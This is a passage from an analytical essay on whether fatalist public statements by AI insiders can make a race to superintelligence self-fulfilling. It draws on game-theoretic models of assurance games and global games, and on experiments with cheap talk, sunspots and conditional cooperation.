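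| Version of the game | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Threshold belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Example with a larger prize | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | none |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | none |
| After lowering mutual racing | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | none |
| After lowering racing alone | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
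| After raising mutual restraint | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/9 |

With a threshold of one-ninth, fatalist talk would have to be almost completely convincing to do any damage. It could do damage much more easily in another example from Katzke and Futerman, in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. The United States also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent confident that China would too, and a few discouraging speeches could destroy that much confidence. Showing that AI is an assurance game therefore doesn't show how much fatalism matters, because the threshold could be almost anywhere.

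Some company leaders describe preferences that fit an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes a January 2026 exchange in which someone asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that he would prefer that, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers are only weak evidence against a pure prisoner's dilemma, since an executive risks nothing by favoring a pause that he doesn't expect to happen.

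### Four possible worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a game between two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each state either pauses or races toward superintelligence. The researchers calculate the payoffs from four features of the race instead of choosing them directly.

- The **capability gap** is how far the frontrunner is ahead.
- The **winner's advantage**, W, runs from 0, if the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
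- The **cost of uncontrolled superintelligence**, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. A cost of 4 means that the catastrophe is four times as bad as a safe win is good.
- **Technological uncertainty**, σ, is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. The greater it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's chance of winning.

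A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and one that races has a safety level of 0.85, meaning that its AI would cause a catastrophe 15 percent of the time if it won. If P is the state's chance of winning, s its own safety level and r its rival's, its expected payoff is

P × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − P) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C].

The first part covers winning and the second covers losing. C appears in both because a catastrophe hurts both states, whichever of them causes it. The security formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* leaves this out.

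Roussel and colleagues find four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause. In Preemption, both race because each fears losing more than catastrophe. In Subversion, the leading state pauses, while the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Trust is an assurance game, in which each state prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to race if it expects the other to race. Only in Trust can expectations decide the outcome, because each of the other three worlds has just one stable outcome.

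Their formulas also show how large the Trust world is. If two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. Both states race if C is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9, whatever they expect of each other. Between those values they are in the Trust world, where the threshold belief falls from 79 percent when C is 2 to 31 percent when C is 4 and 3 percent when C is 8.

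Fear can therefore make up for a lack of trust. If a state came to see C as 4 instead of 2, it would still pause even if its confidence in its rival fell from 80 to 40 percent. Fatalistic insiders, who say that nobody will hold back, reduce their listeners' confidence in rivals, while alarmed insiders, who warn that AI could kill everyone, make racing seem more harmful. Someone who says both in one interview pushes the audience in opposite directions, and the net effect depends on how much the audience believes each claim.

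The width of the Trust world also depends on the other features. Doubling σ to 0.2 shrinks it to values of C between about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing improves the odds less and states become willing to pause whatever their rivals do. Roussel and colleagues think that the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing, since surveys and government statements suggest that fear of losing control has increased. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. The model also has each state choose only once, although real companies and governments can watch their rivals and respond.

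In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits for good. When this risk is low, restraint cannot last, since either firm would do better by racing. When it is high, always racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival never did. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria. In one of these middle cases, two firms that start level would get 0.40 from pacing together and 0.345 from racing together, measured against their initial profits. But a firm slightly in the lead would get only 0.340 if it slowed down and its rival never did, compared with 0.345 if it raced at once. If it expects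 its rival never to slow down, it therefore races, even though both firms would prefer to pace.

### What companies know about each other

In the Trust world, the payoffs don't determine which of the two outcomes occurs. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that a small amount of private uncertainty can determine the outcome. They studied "global games", in which each player has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs.

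Suppose two companies separately estimate how harmful uncontrolled AI would be, and each holds back if its estimate is above some cutoff. A company whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff cannot tell whether its rival's is slightly higher or lower, so it thinks its rival is 50 percent likely to hold back. It is also indifferent between racing and holding back at the cutoff, so its threshold belief there is 50 percent. As the errors in the estimates become very small, companies hold back wherever the threshold belief is below 50 percent and race wherever it is above. They therefore make the choice that does better against a rival who is equally likely to race or hold back, which game theorists call the risk-dominant choice.

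In the first example of this section, the threshold is two-thirds, so both companies race even though each would get 4 instead of 2 if both held back. For two evenly matched states in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the same reasoning would divide the Trust world at a cost of about 2.9. Below that cost, the states would race even without fatalist talk. Global games give race fatalists a better argument than the prisoner's dilemma does, because fatalists can admit that everyone would prefer mutual restraint and still predict a race on the grounds that restraint is riskier.

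*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which developers copy whatever has worked well for others. Developers who skip precautions work faster but risk losing everything in a disaster. If skipping precautions makes them 1.5 times as fast and the big prize is close, everyone would be better off with safe development once the risk of disaster exceeds 33 percent, but safe development spreads only once the risk exceeds 78 percent. Between 33 and about 67 percent, the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Above that, they form an assurance game, but unsafe development remains risk-dominant, and so still wins, until the risk reaches 78 percent.

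Public information can change this. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, who applied global games to currency crises in the late 1990s, later studied what happens when everyone also hears the same news. Listeners learn from a public report about both the facts and what other listeners now believe. In Morris and Shin's model, a company gives the public report two-thirds of the weight if it cares equally about judging the facts correctly and acting in line with its rivals, and if it has one private report and one public report of equal accuracy. If public information is accurate enough compared with private information, two outcomes can again be stable, and expectations can again determine which one occurs. An executive's remark at a televised conference may therefore affect the race more than a better-informed memo that only one company reads, if the audience thinks the executive knows something.

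Information about rivals can also be dangerous in itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams with randomly assigned capabilities competing to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. In one case, two teams have capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 percent. If each also knows its rival's, the chance rises to 42 percent, because a leader that learns its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Halving the teams' hostility to each other lowers the last two figures to 19 and 23 percent.

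Armstrong and colleagues vary what teams know about each other's capabilities, not their intentions. Their model suggests that telling a company its rival is only a month behind may be dangerous, but they don't consider what happens if the company learns that its rival would like to slow down. Their results therefore don't imply that insiders should keep quiet about their rivals altogether. They also calculate a single equilibrium for each case, so their model contains no better outcome that pessimism could prevent.

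### Rivals who are behind

One objection to treating AI as an assurance game is that a company or country in second place gains most by continuing while the leader waits. Roussel and colleagues' model supports this. With the same winner-takes-all prize and low uncertainty, the Trust world disappears once the leader would win an equal contest about four times in five. The laggard then races while the leader pauses at some levels of C, and mutual pausing and mutual racing are not both stable at any level. Fatalist talk can therefore do the most harm between close competitors. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found that participants' positions in a race affected how safely they acted.

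Fudenberg and Koh suggest getting around the problem by letting the follower catch up. In their pacing equilibrium, the follower develops at full speed until it draws level. The leader waits for it, perhaps after racing a little further, and then both advance only as fast as safety research allows. Nobody has to trust the follower to hold back while it is behind. But the leader has to give up its lead, and if safety research is too far behind, the leader would rather race forever than wait. The arrangement is also difficult for a company that justifies racing by saying that the most careful developer must stay in front.

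### Restraint that nobody can see

A company willing to hold back if its rival does also needs a way to tell whether the rival is holding back. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Governments may refuse the monitoring an agreement would require, and better algorithms may eventually let people build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware.

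Companies can also hide progress by keeping their best models internal. In a version of their pacing model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals see a new AI model only when its developer deploys it. A company that secretly speeds up then builds a lead before anyone can respond, and the lead grows with the delay before rivals find out. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing can be sustained only if that delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models could shorten it, which would make such oversight useful for coordination as well as safety. But racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay is, so shortening it doesn't guarantee restraint.

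This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about capabilities made disaster more likely. But the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't change it, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to choose a lower one. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so the same knowledge lets them deter cheating.

Katzke and Futerman respond to the verification problem by arguing that monitoring doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to raise each side's confidence above its threshold belief, which would be easy if the threshold were one-ninth and hard if it were nine-tenths. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centers, which other countries could see. But they think arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because AI's military and civilian uses look alike. Pacing falls somewhere between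 the two in how easily it can be verified. Nobody can tell from a satellite photograph whether a company is improving its models at full speed or half speed in its existing data centers.

Beliefs about a rival's character matter as well as beliefs about its current conduct. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or the type that never stops, and that it learns of a rival's decision to stop only after a delay. They consider a situation so dangerous that each firm would stop at once if its rival did. If trust in the rival's rationality is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. An insider who says that a competitor will never slow down is describing it as the type that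 never stops. If listeners believe this, their trust may fall from high to intermediate, where stopping is possible but no longer likely, or from intermediate to low, where it is impossible.

Better monitoring can also backfire in this model. Each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting. At intermediate levels of trust, improving detection can at first remove the equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, and restore it only when detection becomes fast enough.

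Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the self-fulfilling part of the danger is real. They argued in July 2025 that countries were not yet racing to AGI, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between countries. A country that started racing because it thought a race was inevitable might therefore cause one. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China still did not appear determined to reach superintelligence first, but might feel compelled to try if the story of a race became widely accepted. This is a judgment about how Chinese leaders would react, not evidence that they have reacted. The two papers don't independently support each other because they share two authors, one of whom, Leonard Dung, also worked on *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*.

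### More than two companies

Most of these models have two players, but several companies compete at the frontier. Suppose the company in the first example, with its threshold of two-thirds, has four rivals, and holding back is worthwhile only if all four do the same. If the rivals decide independently, the company must be just over 90 percent confident in each of them, because 0.9 to the fourth power is about 0.656, slightly below the threshold. Lowering its confidence in each rival from 95 to 90 percent would be just enough to make it race. Additional rivals therefore make restraint harder and more vulnerable to pessimistic talk.

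Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams usually meant more danger. In the case described earlier, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60 percent when no team knows any team's capabilities, and from 42 to 67 percent when every team knows all of them. Rendall and colleagues add that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, and cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

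Few of those projects could have matched the leading companies, though, and Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model by arguing that computing power and talent are highly concentrated. Fudenberg and Koh also argue that some of their results hold for more than two firms if each can immediately see the others stop. When the danger is high enough, the last firm still racing would prefer to stop too. The firm before it knows this and can safely stop first, and the same reasoning applies back to the first firm.

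How confident a company must be in its rivals also depends on how many of them must hold back for restraint to be worthwhile. If a company with four rivals can tolerate one that keeps racing, it needs to be only about 71 percent confident that each will hold back, compared with 90 percent if all four must. An agreement that could survive one defector would therefore be much harder to undermine with predictions of failure than one that required everyone to take part.

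## How a public statement changes what rivals expect

In the two-company example, a rival executive's interview lowered a company's confidence that the rival would hold back. The drop, from 75 to 60 percent, was enough to start a race. The example assumed that the interview would have this effect. Real executives have heard many such interviews and know why their competitors give them. How much a statement changes their expectations depends on what they think it reveals about the speaker.

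### What a rival can learn from an interview

Suppose the listening company believes that firms planning to race say "nobody will slow down" 60 percent of the time. Firms willing to hold back say it 30 percent of the time, because they feel the competition too. If the company starts out 75 percent confident in its rival and then hears the remark, Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence) gives a new confidence of

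(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 0.6.

If the rival has the chance to make the remark and doesn't, the company's confidence that the rival will hold back rises to 84 percent. But if firms that race and firms that hold back make the remark equally often, hearing it doesn't change that confidence. This company needs to be two-thirds confident to hold back, so it will race after hearing the remark if it thinks racers are more than one and a half times as likely to make it as firms that hold back.

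There is good reason to think that insiders' remarks are informative, because insiders have seen unreleased models and heard the arguments inside their companies. Some also give up money to speak, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic before his equity vested. Economists call an act a costly signal if it would be too expensive for someone with other intentions to imitate, and someone who only wanted to advertise Anthropic's models is unlikely to have quit. Coxon may have given up less than it seems, though. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, predicted that he would probably have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week.

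However, insiders know their own company best. An Anthropic executive who says that nobody will slow down is well placed to speak for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, let alone for companies in China. A rival should therefore revise its opinion of Anthropic and mostly ignore the claim about other companies. It may already know much of what the statement reveals about Anthropic, since researchers move between the leading companies and talk to each other.

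Rivals also know that they are not the only audience. A company that makes the remark is also reassuring investors that it will keep building, telling recruits that turning down the job would change nothing, and telling legislators that strict rules would only help someone less careful. A company willing to hold back needs money, staff and favorable rules as much as one that plans to race. The more often both kinds of company make the remark for these reasons, the less a rival can learn from it about what a company plans to do.

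### Farrell, Aumann and the stag hunt

An executive's remark about the race is usually cheap talk, meaning a statement that binds no one and that the speaker gives up nothing to make. Economists disagree about how much cheap talk can do. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that it has some value but does not reliably lead people to the best outcome. They propose two tests for a statement of intent. The statement is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

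Telling a friend you hope to eat with "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner" passes both tests. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both, because the speaker does better by cheating whether or not the listener believes it.

Assurance games fall in between. In Farrell and Rabin's example, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing, while the other gets 8 because there is no competition for the rabbits. If a hunter says "I plan to hunt stag" and expects to be believed, that hunter will want to hunt stag, since 9 is better than 8, so the promise is self-committing. But a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, since 8 is better than 7, so the promise is not self-signaling.

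The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that because both kinds of hunter would make the same promise, the promise "conveys no information about what the players will do" and should not affect the outcome. By Bayes' rule, a promise that is equally likely from either kind leaves the listener's confidence unchanged. Karpf makes a similar point about AI companies, writing that their leaders will drop any promise once it becomes inconvenient.

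Joseph Farrell replied to an earlier version of this argument in 1988. He thought it was compelling if the speaker decides what to do before speaking, but much less clear if the speaker decides afterward. A speaker who hasn't yet decided, and who thinks the listener will believe the promise, does best to keep it. The promise is then self-fulfilling, because it comes true when both sides expect it to. Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would help a good deal to get the hunters to hunt the stag.

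Aumann's reasoning implies that a company has no reason to tell its rival that nobody will hold back, because it benefits from the rival's restraint whatever it intends to do itself. In the two-company example, a company that holds back gets 4 if its rival does too and 0 if the rival races, while a company that races gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if both race. A rival who thought it was the only audience would have to take such a fatalist remark seriously, because the speaker could only lose by making it. Executives who make the remark in public are therefore either being candid or talking mainly to somebody else.

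### Experiments with promises

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested whether announcements help players coordinate. In one game, a safe choice paid 800 points whatever the other player did. A risky choice paid 1,000 if both players made it and nothing if only one did, so a player needed to be 80 percent confident that the other would take the risk before taking it too. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, reports that in the last 11 of the 22 rounds, both players took the risk in none of the games without messages, in 53 percent when one player could announce a plan, and in 90 percent when both could.

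However, the safe choice in this game paid 800 whatever the other player did, so players who chose it had no reason to mislead anyone, and Aumann's objection didn't apply. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared this game with one that gave players a reason to lie, using volunteers at the University of Manchester. In the second game, the safe choice paid 900 if the other player took the risk and 700 otherwise. Without messages, people behaved much the same in both games. When both players could announce their plans, joint risk-taking rose from 2 to 70 percent in the first game but only from 5.5 to 18.5 percent in the second. Even after both players in the second game had promised to take the risk, fewer than half of their choices kept the promise. Messages also raised the share of second games in which only one player took the risk, from 27 to 47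 percent.

Charness found almost the opposite with students in Barcelona. They played ten rounds with changing partners, in games with threshold beliefs from two-thirds to seven-eighths. In each round, one player marked "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B" (the risky choice) on a slip of paper, and then both players chose. Senders promised B 95 percent of the time and kept 94 percent of those promises. Both players took the risk in 86 percent of games, compared with 16 percent when nobody could send a message. When Charness used the payoffs from Clark and colleagues' second game, both players still took the risk 84 percent of the time. The two studies' results may differ because Charness used one sender instead of two, because he used paper instead of a computer, or because students in the two cities expected different things of each other.

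Charness then tested Farrell's point about timing by making senders choose before they wrote their messages. With this order, both players took the risk in only 38 percent of games, compared with 13 percent for the same payoffs without messages, and the difference was not statistically significant on a cautious test. Two of the six groups cooperated almost all the time, two almost never, and two were still divided at the end. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised cooperation 79 percent of the time, but both players cooperated in only 2 percent of games.

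| Experiment | Who announced a plan | Both took the risk, without messages | Both took the risk, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | one player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | both players | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, no reason to lie | both players | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, reason to lie | both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, message before choice | one player | 16% | 86% |
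| Charness, choice before message | one player | 13% | 38% |

Aumann was therefore wrong that self-serving promises never matter, but right that an incentive to lie can make them much weaker. Timing may be a particular problem for AI companies. A company that has already bought the computing power for its next model is like a sender who chose before speaking, so its rivals have reason to doubt a promise to go slowly. Still, Farrell and Rabin point out that antitrust law discourages competitors from saying "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine," even though a cheater would make the same promise. Experiments broadly support the concern that such talk can work.

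These experiments mostly tested promises, while race fatalism is closer to announcing the safe choice. Few of Charness's senders announced it, but when they did, their partners tended to follow. In the sessions with Cooper and colleagues' payoffs, 20 senders announced the safe choice, and both players made it in 19 of those cases. When senders chose before writing, both players did so in 32 of 33 cases, but in the main sessions they did so in only 7 of 15. Senders may have announced the safe choice because trust in their group had already collapsed, so the messages may not have caused the outcome. Clark and colleagues saw a similar pattern when both players sent messages. People tended to play safe unless both had promised to take the risk.

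### Announcements that contain no information

If a public statement can change what people do even when they know it contains no information about the facts, then rivals could give an insider's claim no weight as evidence and still respond to it. Economists call such a statement a "sunspot", after a nineteenth-century theory that solar activity drives the business cycle. A sunspot affects behavior only by giving people a shared guess about what everyone else will do.

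*Sunspots in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Fisher, 2005) gave the first direct evidence of this. Five buyers and five sellers traded in a market with two possible equilibrium prices, one better for some traders and the other better for the rest. Before trading, they saw a public announcement forecasting the price. When traders submitted sealed bids, the market always came to follow the announcements. When they could watch each other's bids and offers as they came in, it followed them only occasionally. If the same holds for AI companies, talk about the race should matter less when companies can see what their rivals are doing. Outside evaluators with access to internal models would then weaken the effect of fatalist talk as well as make cheating easier to detect.

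In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Arifovic and Jiang (2014) studied a game much closer to Merton's bank. Ten participants each had money in an experimental bank and chose in every round whether to withdraw it or wait. Waiting paid best if enough of the others waited too, but a run left those who had waited with nothing. Before each round, everyone saw a forecast of either high or low withdrawals. A computer generated the forecasts at random, and the instructions warned that the experimenter knew no better than the participants how many people would withdraw.

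In an experiment by Arifovic and Jiang, waiting was the better choice for a depositor only if a large enough share of depositors waited. They varied the required share and ran six groups at each level. In theory, every group could have followed the forecasts, but only some did.

- When only 20 percent had to wait, people ignored the forecasts and left their money in the bank. On average, 0.21 of the ten withdrew after a low forecast and 0.26 after a high one.
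- When 90 percent had to wait, nearly everyone withdrew whatever the forecast said, with averages of 8.09 and 8.78.
- When 70 percent had to wait, about five more people withdrew after a high forecast than after a low one. Four of the six groups switched between waiting and running for all 50 rounds, as the forecasts changed.

The other two groups in the 70 percent condition followed the forecasts at first. But during two early spells of low forecasts, withdrawals didn't fall far enough to match them. After 20 to 26 rounds, people stopped paying attention to the forecasts and ran on the bank for the rest of the session. An optimistic forecast that fails may therefore do more harm than good, because people are less likely to believe the next one.

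In theory, expectations could have decided the outcome at all three levels, so claims that oversight is doomed may matter in fewer AI races than the game-theoretic models suggest.

Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues repeated the game with 1,246 people in Amsterdam and Valencia (*Ten Isn’t Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, 2020), and the forecasts had less effect. With the 70 percent requirement, only two of twelve groups of ten were following the forecasts at the end. Five had settled on running and five on waiting. All eight groups of 78 to 90 people ended in a run, although one followed the forecasts for a while first. When only half of the depositors had to wait, every group of either size learned to wait. Standard theory predicted no difference between groups of ten and ninety. The handful of companies at the frontier are closer in number to the small groups,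 which is the more hopeful comparison. But forecasts influenced even the small groups only some of the time.

The AI industry also differs from the laboratory in ways that could make public statements either more or less influential. Participants were mostly students, who earned about $14 in Arifovic and Jiang's study and 22 euros on average in the larger one. They couldn't talk to each other, and they had no reputation to protect. An executive who breaks a public promise can lose the trust of employees and regulators, which might make such promises more credible than those on Charness's slips of paper. But a company with billions of dollars at stake has far more reason to check a claim before acting on it than a student does.

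The bank experiments also began with practice rounds in which the researchers made the forecasts come true, because earlier studies had found that people needed this training before they would follow a sunspot. The AI industry may have had similar training, since companies have raced for years while insiders said they would. This would make a forecast of racing easier to believe than one of restraint, even if both outcomes were equally possible.

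Evidence from real markets involves higher stakes but is harder to interpret. Arifovic and Jiang cite a study of the European debt crisis, which found that borrowing costs for Greece, Ireland and Portugal were higher when politicians spoke more negatively. They also mention a letter Senator Charles Schumer published in June 2008, questioning whether the bank IndyMac could survive. Critics blamed the letter for the panic among IndyMac's depositors. But politicians have more reason to speak negatively when a country's finances are getting worse, and IndyMac had already lost heavily on mortgages. The laboratory forecasts avoid this problem because they were random, so nothing about the bank could have caused them.

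### What Schulman's signature could add

Most people at the leading AI companies have probably heard colleagues say in private that the race frightens them. A public statement with many signatures may change what they can expect of each other, even if it tells them nothing new about AI or about each other's opinions.

A public statement differs from a private one because it can create common knowledge, where everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in his 2001 book *Rational Ritual* that public ceremonies help to do this because everyone present can see that everyone else is there. Advertisers pay for a similar effect during the Super Bowl. Apple introduced the Macintosh with a commercial during the 1984 game. A new kind of computer was a sensible purchase only if enough other people were going to buy one, and each viewer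 knew that millions of others had seen the same commercial.

Suppose two AI companies would each hold back if the other did. Each learns this about the other from a friend who works there, but neither knows that the other has found out. Each reasons that its rival still expects it to race and will therefore race, so it races too. Both race even though each is right about what the other wants. If they had signed a joint statement of their wishes, each would have seen the other's name and known that the other could see its own.

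Charness describes an experiment by Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer in which players did best by matching their group's median choice, and some medians paid everybody more than others. In later rounds, the researchers changed the payoffs so that players could profit only if the group reached a high median. Groups moved toward the better outcomes when everyone knew that everyone faced the new payoffs, but the median stayed the same when players learned about the change only privately.

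John Schulman hoped that signing the July statement would create common knowledge of something more modest, namely that coordination mechanisms might be needed. He added in *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like companies to start designing them voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. Signatories at several companies now know that the others also see the need. They don't know that any company would slow down if its rivals did, which is what the two companies in the example needed to learn. The people who added comments were also speaking for themselves, not for their employers.

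The statement also says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Everyone in the industry presumably knew this, but now many of them had said it together. This is discouraging for a company considering whether to stop by itself, but it could encourage one considering an agreement, because it suggests that rivals are racing under pressure rather than by choice.

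### "This is dangerous" and "nobody will stop"

Like Leo Gao's comment, the July statement both warns of danger and says that competition discourages anyone from slowing down alone. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, these two messages have opposite effects on a rival.

Different audiences may also respond to different parts of an insider's statement. People respond most to what is new to them. Researchers at a rival company have already read the same safety papers, so another warning may hardly affect them, and they may learn more from a hint about the speaker's plans. The public knows less about the danger, so the warning itself may be new to them. If so, an insider could frighten voters into demanding rules and, in the same interview, convince competitors that nobody will slow down before the rules arrive.

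Commentators have interpreted Coxon's warning differently. Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, quotes it and asks whether a prudent pause would be enough or whether someone will have to pull the plug. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark about China addressed only the claim that nobody will stop. Neither reaction shows what rival executives concluded. Gardels reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Dario Amodei's September call for a slower pace, at least in principle. But they were responding to a proposal for a joint slowdown, not a forecast that nobody would slow down, and endorsing it required no sacrifice.

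### The sales-pitch charge

Critics explain these warnings more simply, as a way to attract investors. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, seventeen days before Anthropic raised $30 billion. Investors can take a warning that AI is the most consequential technology in history as a sign of how much it could be worth. A company that presents itself as the responsible one also gains an advantage over its competitors, and the claim that China is catching up makes investing feel patriotic.

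The timing proves little, since a deal of that size was almost certainly under negotiation before the essay appeared. But executives do have a motive to reassure investors, who want to hear that the company will keep going before they pay for years of computing power. This motive helps explain why executives would say that nobody can stop, even though saying so can only make their rivals less willing to hold back.

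Karpf, a critic of the companies, replies that the insiders sincerely believe they are close to building superintelligent AI and that it might end humanity. He thinks they are wrong, and calls them ideologues. But he also thinks their warnings feed another round of hype, whatever they intend. A person can believe a warning and profit from it, so showing that insiders benefit doesn't show that they are lying. They may not benefit, either, because a public that believes the warnings may demand a halt to the technology that investors are paying for.

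Critics can also spread the fatalism they attack. The New Republic argues that even if the people building AI wanted to stop, "the system cannot allow it", because employees would defect, investors would sue and China would continue. Karpf predicts in his title that the industry will never restrain itself, although he uses the prediction to argue for fighting new data centers instead of waiting for voluntary promises. Readers who distrust everything AI executives say about danger may still finish these pieces believing the executives' claim that the race can't be stopped.

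Rivals have more reason than the public to treat such remarks as advertising. If they think every company tells investors the same things whatever it plans to do, the remarks will barely change their expectations. But a competitor that reads Amodei's essay as a pitch to investors still has to plan for Anthropic having another $30 billion to spend.

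## What experiments show about people who expect others to defect

In experiments with thousands of people, economists have found that most contribute more to a common effort when they expect others to contribute and less when they don't, which is called conditional cooperation. A company that cared only about money would defect in a prisoner's dilemma whatever its rivals did, so losing confidence in them wouldn't change its behavior. Because most people don't play that way, fatalist talk could do harm even in a prisoner's dilemma, though how much depends on who else is playing.

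### Measuring conditional cooperation

The standard test is a public-goods game. Four strangers each get 20 tokens, which they can keep or put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, even those who contributed nothing. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, while the group gains a net 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each person ends with 32 tokens instead of 20. But someone who kept all 20 while the others contributed everything would end with 44.

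A person who contributes little in this game may be selfish or may expect the others to be. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, separated these two explanations in an experiment with 44 students in Zurich. Each student first chose a contribution in the usual way, then filled in a table stating how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. In every group, a die roll picked one person whose contribution was set by their table, based on what the other three had given. Any line of the table could therefore cost the student real money. Each student played only once, so none had a reputation to build.

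Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another 30 percent were free riders, who entered zero on every line. Six students roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less and less, and three fit no clear pattern. Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less.

In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) combined 17 replications covering more than 7,000 participants and found much the same pattern. Conditional cooperators were the largest group, at 62 percent on average, and free riding was common.

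People who intend to give may also assume that others are like them, so their intentions could explain their expectations rather than the reverse. *Who Cooperates?* (2017) tested this by surveying 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States and changing what they expected. Leading participants to expect more cooperation from others caused them to contribute significantly more. Almost half of the participants were conditional cooperators, who were on average richer, younger and better educated than the rest, as AI researchers tend to be.

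### What one free rider does to a group

Conditional cooperation can make a pessimistic forecast come true, but it can also make a group fail when nobody was pessimistic to begin with. Suppose four people play repeatedly. In the first round, each gives what they expect the others to give, and after that, each gives the average of what the other three gave in the previous round. If they all start by expecting 12 tokens, they give 12 in every round. If they all start by expecting 2, they give 2 in every round. Someone who convinced the first group before play began that people would give only 2 would therefore make that prediction come true.

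If a free rider replaces one of the four, the remaining three start by giving 12, but each sees the others give an average of only 8, so each gives 8 in the next round. After that they give 5.3, then 3.6, and cooperation soon disappears. A pessimist would be right about this group too, but gloomy expectations would only make the collapse come sooner, since it happens without them.

Fischbacher and colleagues thought that most real groups resemble the second one, which would explain why contributions fall over time in almost all repeated public-goods experiments. Some people give nothing whatever the others do, and most conditional cooperators give a little less than they see others give, so contributions fall even in groups with a cooperative majority. The researchers therefore thought stable cooperation among anonymous strangers was very unlikely.

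Gächter (2007) pointed out that the outcome depends on which types of people are in the group and what they know about each other. Conditional cooperators who know they are among their own kind should be able to keep cooperation high, but the same people will shirk if the others shirk. He concluded that "belief management matters for voluntary cooperation". The July signatories were attempting roughly this kind of belief management when they put their names on one list.

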